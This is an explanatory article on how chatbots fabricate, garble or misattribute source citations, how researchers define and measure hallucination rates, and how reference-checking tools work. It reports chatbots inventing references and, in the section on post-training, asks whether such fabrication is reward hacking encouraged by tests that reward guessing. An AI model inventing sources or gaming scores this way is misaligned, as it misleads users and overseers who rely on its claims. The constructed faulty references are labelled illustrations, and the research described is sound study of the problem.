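# Accuracy and Fabrication of Source Citations in Chatbot Answers, and How Graders Assess Them

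## What can be wrong with a citation in a chatbot's answer?

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings, called parameters, but does not give the program a store of documents to look up. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek use language models to answer people's questions in conversation.

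Chatbots often cite sources, which makes their answers look checkable. Some of the cited works do not exist. Others exist, but the answer gives the wrong year or journal. Others are described correctly but contain nothing that supports the sentence they accompany.

A *reference* is the bibliographic description of a source, including its authors, title, journal or website, year, and often an identifier. A *citation* links a particular claim in an answer to a reference, though researchers often use "citation" for both. The difference matters because anyone can check a reference against a library catalogue without reading the chatbot's answer, but judging a citation requires comparing the claim with the source.

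Faulty references are older than chatbots. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citations in the age of language models, cites early studies that found wrong names, years and page numbers in scholarly papers, as well as some sources that did not exist. Those errors mostly came from carelessness. Language models now also invent references on a large scale, because references follow a fixed pattern that a model can reproduce without a real source.

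### From memory or from a search

How a chatbot produces a reference affects what is likely to be wrong with it. A chatbot that answers from memory writes the reference as it writes any other sentence, using what the model learned in training. A search-based chatbot retrieves documents or web pages and can point to them. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) call the first approach "parametric", after the model's parameters, and the second "non-parametric".

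Most of the search-based systems in that survey retrieve documents first and pass them to the model with the question. In some, the model writes the answer first and the system then looks for sources that match it. A source found this way may well support a sentence even though the sentence did not come from it.

Something similar happens when a person asks for sources after the answer is finished. In *Comparative Evaluation*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek 20 patient questions about rosacea, a skin disease, without web search. They then asked each chatbot for the "specific external references used". The chatbots had retrieved no sources, so any list they returned was newly written from memory. Claude gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave some every time.

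It can be hard for a user to tell whether a chatbot searched the web. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) left the chatbot's automatic web search available, as an ordinary user would, and did not record which of its 350 answers used it.

Searching the web makes a chatbot less likely to invent a source, since any page it retrieves must exist, but invented sources still occur. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put medical questions to three chatbots that could search the web. Among the references in 720 answers, 23 matched no real publication. A chatbot can also copy a retrieved page's date incorrectly or cite the page for a sentence it doesn't support.

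### Existence, details and support

Three separate questions cover most of what can go wrong. Does the source exist? Are its details right? Does it support the claim?

A *fabricated reference* is a reference to a work that does not exist. Such references seldom look odd, because each part looks right by itself. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a study of four models, describes their usual features: plausible surnames from the right field, combined into a group that never wrote together; a respected journal or conference, paired with a title it never published; and a title that nearly paraphrases a real one.

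An *inaccurate reference* describes an existing work but gets one or more details wrong, such as an author's initial, a page number or the DOI. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that leads to one published work. Entering the code into the DOI system's online resolver should lead to the work's current web page, even if the publisher has moved it. This works only if somebody keeps the record up to date, which is why the DOI Foundation's *The Identifier* calls persistence "a function of organizations, not of technology".

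Looking up a DOI is a quick but limited check on a reference. A working DOI shows only that some work is registered under it, so the reader still has to compare the title and authors. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested three chatbots on the intensive care of brain injuries and found three fabricated references with working identifiers. A broken DOI is also weak evidence that a work doesn't exist. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models get the DOI wrong more often than any other field in references to real works.

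An *unsupported citation* points to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort these failures into nine categories. Some can be found by comparing the wording, such as when the source reports side effects in 30% of participants and the citing sentence says 50%, or when the source found an effect and the sentence denies it. Others take some understanding of the subject to find, such as when a finding about Twitter is presented as a finding about all social media, or when the source supports only half of the sentence or has nothing on the point at all. A 2015 review of the medical literature, discussed in the same paper, put the total rate of such errors by human authors at about a quarter, including minor ones.

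A citation can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Prompt matters*, Warren, Edmonds and colleagues (2024) checked 254 citations from four chatbots' answers about Peyronie's disease, a urological condition. In 28 cases, the source was real but did not contain the information. In 16 cases, the link led to a different source from the one named, but that source did contain the information. Checking only whether the sources existed would have missed the first problem, and checking only whether the linked page backed the claim would have missed the second.

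In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) would also ask whether the source cited in a health answer is adequate for the reader's situation and for what the reader plans to do. An outdated study of a different group of patients can be a poor basis for a decision even if it is real, is cited with the right details and supports the sentence. Checking citations does not settle this, because it is a judgement about the quality of evidence.

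### A constructed example

The example below is constructed: the paper is real, but no chatbot produced the faulty versions.

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write short literature reviews on 42 topics. They then looked up all 636 works in the reference lists. Suppose that a chatbot's answer contains the sentence "In a 2023 test, 18% of the works that GPT-4 cited did not exist", and gives this reference for it:

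> Walters, W. H., & Wilder, E. I. (2023). Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations ...

Nothing is wrong here. The paper exists, the details are right, and 18% is the figure that Walters and Wilder report. Now suppose that the same sentence comes with a slightly different reference:

> Walters, W. H., & Wilder, E. I. (2022). Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT. *Scientific Reports*, 13, 14045. DOI: 10.1038/s41598-023-41023-5

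This reference is inaccurate. The year is wrong, and two digits of the DOI are swapped, so the code may lead nowhere or to somebody else's article. The source still exists and supports the claim, and a reader who searches for the title will find it quickly. The wrong year can still mislead. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a careful reader might dismiss a sound result about GPT-4 if the reference dates the paper to 2022. Errors in the title cause more trouble. Walters and Wilder point out that replacing one title word with a synonym makes the title less useful as a search string.

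A third version keeps the authors and invents the rest:

> Walters, W. H., & Wilder, E. I. (2023). Invented sources in student essays: A survey of forty university libraries. *College & Research Libraries*, 84(5), 612–630.

Both researchers and the journal are real, and the subject is close to the researchers' own, but the article is fabricated. The sentence in the answer happens to be true, but the citation gives no reason to believe it because there is no source to support it. The reader may waste a lot of time looking for the article, since failing to find it does not prove that it does not exist. The two researchers also get credit or blame for a survey they never carried out.

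In the last version, the citation is unsupported. The reference is again correct in every detail, but it now follows a different sentence: "When GPT-4 cites a source, the source fails to back the statement in 18% of cases." The 18% in the paper's abstract is the share of cited works that do not exist. Walters and Wilder did not compare GPT-4's statements with the contents of its sources, so their paper cannot support a claim about how often the two agree.

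This is the hardest of the three faults to notice. A reader who follows the link finds a real paper on the right subject with the right number in it, and can catch the mistake only by reading what the number measures. The citation should protect the reader from false claims, but here it makes one look well supported. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking is laborious, the mere sight of citations may act as "a stopping cue", though they have not tested this.

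### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Many studies report the faults they find as one percentage, the hallucination rate. This is the share of references that are faulty by the research team's own definition. The word *hallucination* is used loosely. OpenAI applies it to wrong dates and definitions as well as invented sources in its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* Liu and colleagues note in their study of medical questions that a hallucinated reference can mean one with wrong details, a work that does not exist, or content that a real source does not contain.

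Walters and Wilder treat a work as real if they can find a match or near-match for its title and authors together, and they count wrong journals, years and page numbers separately. In the rosacea study, Uçar and colleagues used a similarly narrow rule, counting a reference as hallucinated only if they could find no publication for it. Several of the same researchers tested the same three chatbots in the same week of December 2025 for *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* (Uçar, Bostan and colleagues, 2026), but there they also counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The hallucination rates in the two papers therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

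Other teams count any wrong detail. Seifi and Seyfi do so, with "fabrication" as a separate and smaller category. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, a benchmark for tools that check references, turn the strict rule into a formula. They compare five fields with the published record, score each field 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it is not, and multiply:

*S* = title × authors × identifier × venue × year

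If any factor is zero, the product is zero and the reference is classed as "fake". The matching rules do allow for variant forms of a name, and for a paper that came out as a preprint one year and in a journal the next. In *AI in conjunctivitis research*, Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025) had annotators flag irrelevant references as well as fake and inaccurate ones.

The faulty versions of the constructed example fare differently under these rules:

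| Rule | Wrong year and DOI | Invented title | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Uçar and colleagues, rosacea | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Uçar and colleagues, scabies | Not counted: one key detail wrong, not two | Counted | Not counted |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Shi and colleagues | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
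| Hasnain and colleagues | Counted | Counted | Counted only if an annotator finds the source irrelevant |

The choice of rule can roughly double the reported rate. For the same 300 references, Seifi and Seyfi report a hallucination rate of 55.0% and a fabrication rate of 28.3%. The rate also depends on where researchers search. Bernstein and colleagues count a work as hallucinated if PubMed, a large index of medical literature, does not list it, so a real book or an article from an unindexed journal could be wrongly counted.

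Most of these rules can also give a low rate no matter how many of the cited sources fail to support the claims. Bernstein and colleagues did not check whether the sources backed the claims, so they treat their share of fully correct references as an upper bound on how reliable the citations are.

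## Why do language models invent references?

A language model writes a reference one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The chatbot's software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

In the constructed example's reference to Walters and Wilder's paper, a closing bracket is almost certain to follow "(2023", because nearly every reference in this style has one there. The journal is harder to predict, since several journals publish papers on bibliographic errors. The DOI, 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5, is partly predictable. "10.1038" identifies the publisher, "s41598" the journal and "023" the year, so a model trained on many DOIs can get these parts right even for an article that was not in its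 training data. The digits "41032" belong to this article alone and can't be predicted from the rest of the reference, so the model must have stored them to get them right. If it hasn't, other digits will be the most likely, and the model will produce a wrong DOI that looks just as plausible.

The rest of the reference divides in the same way. The layout, a field's common surnames and its journal names recur in thousands of references, but the exact combination of authors, title, year and DOI appears only where somebody cites or lists that one work.

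In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to get a whole reference right than a single field. They had nine models write roughly 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics, then checked each field against OpenAlex, a large open index of research, and against web searches. When asked for five references at a time, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, got 46% of titles, 43% of years and 16% of author lists right, but only 10.5% of its references were right in every field. For the weakest model, asked for 15 at a time, that figure was 0.4%. Switching between eight citation styles made almost no difference, as one would expect if formatting is the easy part.

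If the five fields were correct or incorrect independently of each other, Qwen2.5-32B would have produced a perfect reference less than 1% of the time. The actual rate was about 15 times higher, so correct details tend to occur together. The model seems to reproduce some records whole and assemble others from parts. Niimi (2025) gives an example of the second kind in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*. When asked for papers on a marketing method, GPT-4.1 combined some author names, the start of a title and a journal from different real publications into one reference, and made up the rest.

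It is tempting to blame the token-by-token method itself. A model that has already written an author and a year may have no true way to finish the reference. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, reply that this is not a statistical cause. Any assignment of probabilities to whole documents *D* can be rewritten exactly as a chain of next-token probabilities:

log *D*(*t*₁ … *t*ₘ) = Σ log *D*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

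An ideal model could therefore write one token at a time without ever getting stuck, though a real model still might because its computing power is limited. The more basic question is why models give false references so much probability.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala argue that some invention follows from being good at prediction. Their proof concerns *calibrated* models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the claims it generates with a certain probability appear about that often, on average, in real text.

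Suppose that 20% of the facts of some kind in the training data appear there exactly once. A classic statistical estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, implies that about 20% of the facts in further text from the same source will be new. A calibrated model has to leave about 20% of its probability for these unseen facts. Because it cannot distinguish them from unseen falsehoods, which are far more numerous, nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

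In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ single-occurrence share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and the single-occurrence share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. With a billion documents, the last term is about 0.0002. The third term is tiny for any kind of fact that can be false in far more ways than it can be true. For a calibrated model, only the single-occurrence share is then significant. Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of these facts appear only once, about half of the lunches the model reports will be fictitious.

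References fit the assumptions unevenly:

| Assumption | Fit with references |
|---|---|
| Facts are arbitrary: the rest of the training data does not give them away | Good. No rule yields a paper's exact title and authors, although the subject narrows both down |
| Falsehoods far outnumber facts | Very good. There are vastly more plausible references than published works |
| No unseen claim is much likelier to be true than the others | Loose. Someone with twenty papers on a disease is a likelier author of another than a stranger to the field |
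| Training documents contain no errors and at most one fact each | Poor, since a reference list holds dozens of facts, some of them wrong. Errors in the data should only make the model worse |
| The model is calibrated | Doubtful for chatbots. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so after it |

The bound is also weak unless many references appear only once in the training data, and Kalai and Vempala think few do. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. They conclude that invented titles are not statistically inevitable, and suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model's parameters have to encode much more than bibliographies. The theorem therefore explains invented papers less well than it explains invented facts of the kind that often appear only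 once, such as what someone ate for lunch. It may still apply to very recent papers, which have had little time to be listed in many places.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They also prove something more general. Take a test set in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors, and use the model to sort them, accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Then, roughly,

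rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

after small corrections for calibration and for the ratio of valid statements to errors. A model that cannot separate real references from invented ones will therefore also write invented ones, whether the cause is missing data or a model too small or too poorly fitted to hold the data. This covers references that appear many times, but it doesn't say how high the sorting error for them is.

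### How often a work appeared in training

Niimi's study suggests that a work must appear in a model's training data far more than a few dozen times before the model cites it without errors. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 results by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had wrong details, and 17 matched nothing.

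Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often a paper appears in GPT-4.1's training data, so Niimi used the number of citations as a stand-in. For the papers that existed, Niimi compared the generated record with the true one using a similarity score that approaches 1 for near-identical text. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count (*r* = 0.75), by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations.

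Niimi also split all 100 records at the median of 818 citations and scored them from 0 (invented) to 2 (fully correct). The average was 1.25 in the upper half and 0.73 in the lower. This comparison is partly circular, because invented papers have no citations and so presumably fall in the lower half. Excluding the 17 invented papers would raise the lower average to about 1.09 and remove most of the gap, so the correlation among existing papers is better evidence.

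Niimi uses a curve fitted to the similarity scores to place the start of memorisation at about 90 citations. The other threshold in the paper, 1,248 citations, is the lowest count among the records that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly. GPT-4.1 can still make errors in references to papers cited more often than that. The paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, a standard way of connecting models to documents, had over 12,000 citations, but GPT-4.1 got its year, venue, volume and pages wrong.

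Language models need more repetition to learn some parts of a reference than others. Among the partly correct records, titles and first authors improved fairly early as citations rose, while co-authors and journal names stayed mostly wrong until a paper had around 1,000 citations. This makes sense because people often mention a paper by its title and first author but seldom list its co-authors outside a bibliography. The difficulty with co-authors also helps to explain why author lists were the least accurate field in Chen and colleagues' test, which scored the whole list as a single field.

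The year showed no relation to citations. Niimi attributes this to the model picking a year typical of the topic, but the prompt may be a simpler explanation. Niimi asked the model for "recent" papers and gave it a template with 2023 as the example year. In all four faulty records that Niimi analyses in detail, the model gave 2023 for an older paper.

A paper's fame can even cause errors. One of those four records lists the same authors as a well-known 2020 paper on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images, but the record's title ends in "A Review and New Perspectives", which isn't part of the paper's. Niimi attributes this to interference between several famous works with similar titles and authors.

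The study covers one model and one discipline, and citation counts also reflect a paper's age and subject. Still, it supports the idea that capacity matters and that a model can store only part of a reference that appears many times in its training data. This cannot explain why the model fills in the missing part when Niimi's prompt expressly allowed blank fields.

### Why the model guesses

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. *Pretraining* on a huge body of text produces a base model, which only continues text. *Post-training* turns this into an assistant, first by having it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then, usually, by rewarding better answers over worse ones. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate.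 Post-training could make chatbots hallucinate less, but the researchers argue that the usual tests of language models encourage hallucination.

Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

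Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose that a model has a half-remembered reference with a 30% chance of being right:

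| | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Answer, no penalty for errors | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 |
| Answer, *t* = 0.75, so the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 |
| "I don't know", with or without the penalty | 0 |

The model should abstain if the penalty applies and write down the reference if it doesn't. (The paper's text gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores at least as well as admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing useful.

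The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only which behaviour earns the most points, not that these tests made chatbots invent references. Most of the ten tests are about mathematics, science, reasoning or programming. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls the work "entirely theoretical".

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive account experimentally. The study used three families of open models, with four versions of each: the base model and three versions saved after successive stages of post-training. All twelve models answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct source. Naboulsi registered the predictions in advance.

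Fabrication was much more common after post-training. For the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. Asking post-trained models for citations raised the share across all questions from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%.

These fabrication rates are probably too high, because a language model with web search judged most of the references, and a check by hand showed that its typical mistake was to call a real work fabricated. The differences between conditions are more trustworthy.

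Two results count against a simple explanation based on rewards. Most of the rise in fabrication had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates examples and earns nothing for a lucky guess. Naboulsi also expected that, if models had learned to bluff, fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where a source exists but is hard to recall. It did not, either in the original twelve models or when three more were added. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven", because models could produce the same results simply by obeying a request for sources. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

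Part of the rise reflects how rarely base models cite anything. In one model family, 5% of the base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% of the final version's. Chen and colleagues removed this difference by making every model fill in a fixed form, and found almost no difference in accuracy between one base model and its post-trained version. Together, the two studies suggest that post-training mainly changes how readily a model writes references and has little effect on which references it can draw on. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), ten commercial models produced no formal references in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for any.

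Even so, a poorly designed reward could easily encourage invention. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, with no information about which works were real. When tested on a family of models that was not in its training data, the program scored the post-trained answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. This difference almost vanished when both answers had the same number of citations, so the program was mainly rewarding answers for citing more works.

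### Is there a signal that a reference is invented?

A model can abstain at the right moments only if its workings distinguish remembered references from invented ones. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) looked for such a difference by having each model generate 1,000 computer science titles, then asking it three times, in separate sessions, who had written each work. The model's answers tended to agree when the work was real, but it often named different people each time when the work was invented.

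The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real reference scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For GPT-4, the questions about authors reached 0.88. Asking ten times whether the work existed did about as well, and combining the two methods did better. The approach worked less well for small models. It also failed when an invented title resembled a famous one. GPT-4 named the same two authors every time for the non-existent *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, because they had written the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

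Naser found a similar pattern without asking any follow-up questions. References that a model gave in at least two of three runs were real 88.9% of the time, and those given by at least three different models were real 95.6% of the time. Real works are mentioned in every model's training data, whereas usually nothing causes an invented reference to recur across runs or models.

Later researchers have looked inside the models using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a piece of text is true. Naboulsi trained a probe on general true and false statements, which it separated well (AUC 0.95). On references written by the same 8-billion-parameter model, it did no better than chance (0.43). A probe trained on references worked well on references from other questions (0.89). Chen and colleagues found even narrower signals in Qwen2.5-32B. Probes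 trained to detect errors in one field of a reference (title, authors, year, venue or DOI) reached 0.81 to 0.92 on that field, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. Neither study found a general falsehood detector that a developer could simply attach to a chatbot.

Chen and colleagues also tried to change the model's accuracy by adjusting some of its 1.8 million artificial neurons. For each reference field, they picked out between 30 and 224 neurons whose activity was associated with errors. Switching off the "title" neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76% to 83%, and switching off the "author" neurons raised correct author lists from 18% to 24%. Switching off the "venue" neurons did not help, and switching off random neurons made every field worse. Each condition had only about 100 references. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold cut correct titles to 5%, but accuracy also collapsed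 in the other four fields, so the change may simply have damaged the model.

These signals show that a model's activity contains information that could help to flag a false reference. They don't show that the model "knows" the reference is false, and Naboulsi explicitly rejects that reading. Agrawal and colleagues asked about finished titles, and both sets of probes used the model's activity over the words of the reference itself, so none of these experiments shows that the information is there before the model starts writing a reference. It might still come in time to delete or mark one.

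### Why models differ so much

None of these explanations predicts how much the models differ. Naser gave ten commercial models the same prompts in four fields and looked for the resulting references in three databases. The share with no close match ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. A web check of 75 unmatched references found that eight were real, so the rates are somewhat too high, but that error is too small to explain a fivefold gap.

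All seven developers train their models on large collections of public text, so the share of references that appear only once in that text should not differ fivefold between them. The standard tests reward guessing by every company's models. Newer models do not always have lower fabrication rates. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

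Model size partly explains why models invent references. Within a family, the larger model had the lower rate. The larger of two versions of Meta's Llama 4 had a rate of 33.5%, against 49.4% for the smaller, and GPT-5-mini had a rate of 11.4%, against 23.3% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Chen and colleagues also found that size helped in Qwen2.5, where the 32-billion-parameter model got more than twice as many references entirely right as the 14-billion-parameter one. They also found that models retrained on the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 recalled references less well than the models they started from, perhaps because the new training displaced stored facts.

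Some models may also be more accurate because they list fewer references. The two GPT-5 models gave about half as many as most of the others did to the same prompts. Chen and colleagues found that the first two references in a list are the most accurate, so a model that stops early should look better. But Haiku 4.5 also gave fewer references than Haiku 3.5, and a larger share of its references had no match. The companies have not published their training text or the details of their rewards, so outside researchers cannot tell how much of the difference in accuracy comes from what a model has stored and how much from how readily it guesses.

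## How is a reference checked against the published literature?

Outside researchers can look up every reference a model writes, though they cannot see what the model has stored. Most search for the title first. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) point out in *HalluCiteChecker* that people usually write titles in full but often shorten authors' names to initials or "et al." and abbreviate journal names, and that many references have no DOI. Researchers also enter any DOI into the resolver to see whether it leads to the same work. They then compare the work's published details with the reference, field by field.

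If a search finds nothing, the checker has to look elsewhere, since no index covers everything. Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, searched PubMed for the DOI, then for the title and authors, and tried Google Scholar if PubMed had no match. Seifi and Seyfi had two specialists check each reference against PubMed, Google Scholar, the DOI resolver and Crossref, where publishers register the details of works they assign DOIs to. If a reference gives a journal, volume and page numbers, the checker can also open that issue and see what appears on those pages.

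A search result is not always proof that a work exists. Google Scholar includes entries drawn only from other papers' reference lists, so an invented reference in a published paper can show up there. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of computational linguistics papers, treats a work as missing if the search returns only the paper that cites it. If a similar work turns up, the study calls the reference hallucinated only if at least two details, such as the title and the venue, match no reliable source. This gives authors the benefit of the doubt but misses some fabrications.

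### Three scoring rules

Having found the faults, researchers need a rule for scoring them. Suppose that a chatbot cites the paper by Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues on whether models can recognise their own invented references. Its real title is *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, and it came out as a preprint in 2023 and in conference proceedings in 2024. The chatbot writes:

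> Agrawal, A., Suzgun, M., Mackey, L., & Kalai, A. T. (2024). Do language models know when they're hallucinating references? *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: EACL 2024*.

If a reference has one wrong word in its title, the wrong year, and no DOI or link, Seifi and Seyfi would rate it on a scale from 0 to 3. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, would check only three fields. Aljamaan and colleagues would add up penalty points for seven items, counting missing information as an error.

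| Rule | How it works | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Seifi and Seyfi | 0: fully accurate. 1: minor error, such as a typo in a name or page number. 2: wrong title, author, journal or year. 3: completely fabricated | 2 |
| Chelli and colleagues | Hallucinated if at least two of title, first author and year are wrong | Hallucinated |
| Aljamaan and colleagues | 2 points each for title, authors, journal and DOI; 1 point each for date, link and relevance to the prompt; maximum 11 | 2 (title) + 2 (DOI) + 1 (date) + 1 (link) = 6 |

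Chelli and colleagues' rule is harsh here, since a reader could find the paper quickly, but it does not count errors outside its three fields. Among the GPT-4 references that passed, only 17 of 84 had an accurate DOI. If an inaccurate DOI were also enough to fail a reference, at least 101 of GPT-4's 119 references (85%) would fail, compared with the 34 (29%) that Chelli and colleagues report.

The 11-point score mixes different kinds of fault. An accurate reference gets 3 points if it lacks a DOI and a link, as many as a reference with a wrong title and a wrong year. A reference also gets a point if the prompt's keywords do not appear in the paper's title, abstract or keyword list, even if every detail is right. SciSpace, a literature search assistant, made no mistakes in the titles, authors, journals or dates of 100 references, but 60 failed the keyword test, so its median score was 1. A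 later study, *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, dropped the link and keyword checks and gave one point each for errors in the title, authors, journal, year and DOI.

Seifi and Seyfi's scale usefully separates non-existent works from badly described ones. But a checker still has to decide how much of a reference can be wrong before it stops describing the real work. If the example also had the wrong authors, some checkers would give it a 2 and others a 3.

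### From a PDF to a verdict

Checking by hand is slow, so several research groups have written programs to do it. Sakai and colleagues divide the work into three steps. The program first finds the reference list in a document and splits it into separate entries (extraction). It then identifies the title, authors and other parts of each entry (recognition). Finally, it searches one or more databases for the work and compares the details (matching). *CheckIfExist* (2026), for example, presents a free tool that searches Crossref, OpenAlex and the research-paper search engine Semantic Scholar, and returns a result within seconds.

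Titles rarely match exactly, because punctuation, capitals or subtitles differ. Programs therefore use *fuzzy matching*, which accepts titles that are similar enough. One common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. For example, if two titles differ only in that one has "hallucinating" where the other has "inventing", the distance is 8. If the longer title has 62 characters, the similarity is 1 − 8/62, or about 0.87. The titles would match at a threshold of 0.85, but not at the 0.9 that Sakai and colleagues require.

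A program that checks references can misread them before it tries to match them. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) retracts a finding from its own first version, that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not resolve to a source. The checking program had extracted the references from PDF files. Where a PDF had lost the space after a DOI, the program joined the DOI to the next words, and the combined string did not resolve. It also mistook pieces of tables for references, and it found no references at all in 16 of the 50 papers.

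İlter then repeated the audit using the authors' source files, which keep the text intact, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%). The first version of the audit had flagged 939 citations, none of which was among these 13. At least 652 of the flagged citations led to the cited work, and 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists.

Newer programs extract references more accurately. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) compared ways of reading reference lists for their detector, CiteTracer. A parser with fixed rules got 85.6% of author lists right, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%.

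### Naser's matching formula

Naser, whose audit covered ten commercial models, combined three comparisons into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity here is the number of words that the two titles share, divided by the number of different words in both titles together. The real title in the example has eight words, and the chatbot changed one of them. The titles therefore share seven words out of nine, which gives 7/9, or about 0.78. The authors are right and the year is wrong:

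60 × 0.78 + 20 × 1 + 20 × 0 ≈ 67

Naser calls a reference "confirmed" if it scores 80 or more in at least one of three databases (Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and "probable" if its best score is 65 to 79. The example is a probable match, but in its main hallucination rates the study counts only confirmed references as real, so the example is counted as hallucinated.

This choice has a large effect on the reported hallucination rate. To validate the groups, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each. The model judged that all 75 confirmed references were real, along with 71 of the 75 probable ones and 8 of the 75 that scored below 65. Probable matches make up 58.3% of the references that the main rates count as hallucinated. If the samples are typical, about 60% of the "hallucinated" references describe real works, mostly with some details wrong. About 17%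 of all the references in the study would then be fabricated, compared with the 42% counted as hallucinated.

Counting probable matches as real also narrows the fivefold gap between the models' rates. The rates then run from 9.3% to 23.8%, a gap of about two and a half times. Much of the original gap therefore comes from some models garbling the details of real works more often than others.

The validation covered only 75 references, so its finding of eight real ones is compatible with a true share of about 5% to 20%. The validator was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and Naser reports no manual check of its verdicts. If it tended to call real works fabricated, as the model in Naboulsi's study did, more than eight of the 75 were real.

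### What the databases miss

A program can find a work only if the databases it searches list that work. These databases cover recent journal articles with DOIs well, but cover books, reports, theses and works in languages other than English less well. In İlter's second audit, automatic checks left 326 references in doubt. İlter judged each of these individually and found that only 13 were fabricated. Most of the others were real papers that the program had failed to match, but 79 were items such as blog posts, technical reports and theses, and 19 were publications that the indexes did not list.

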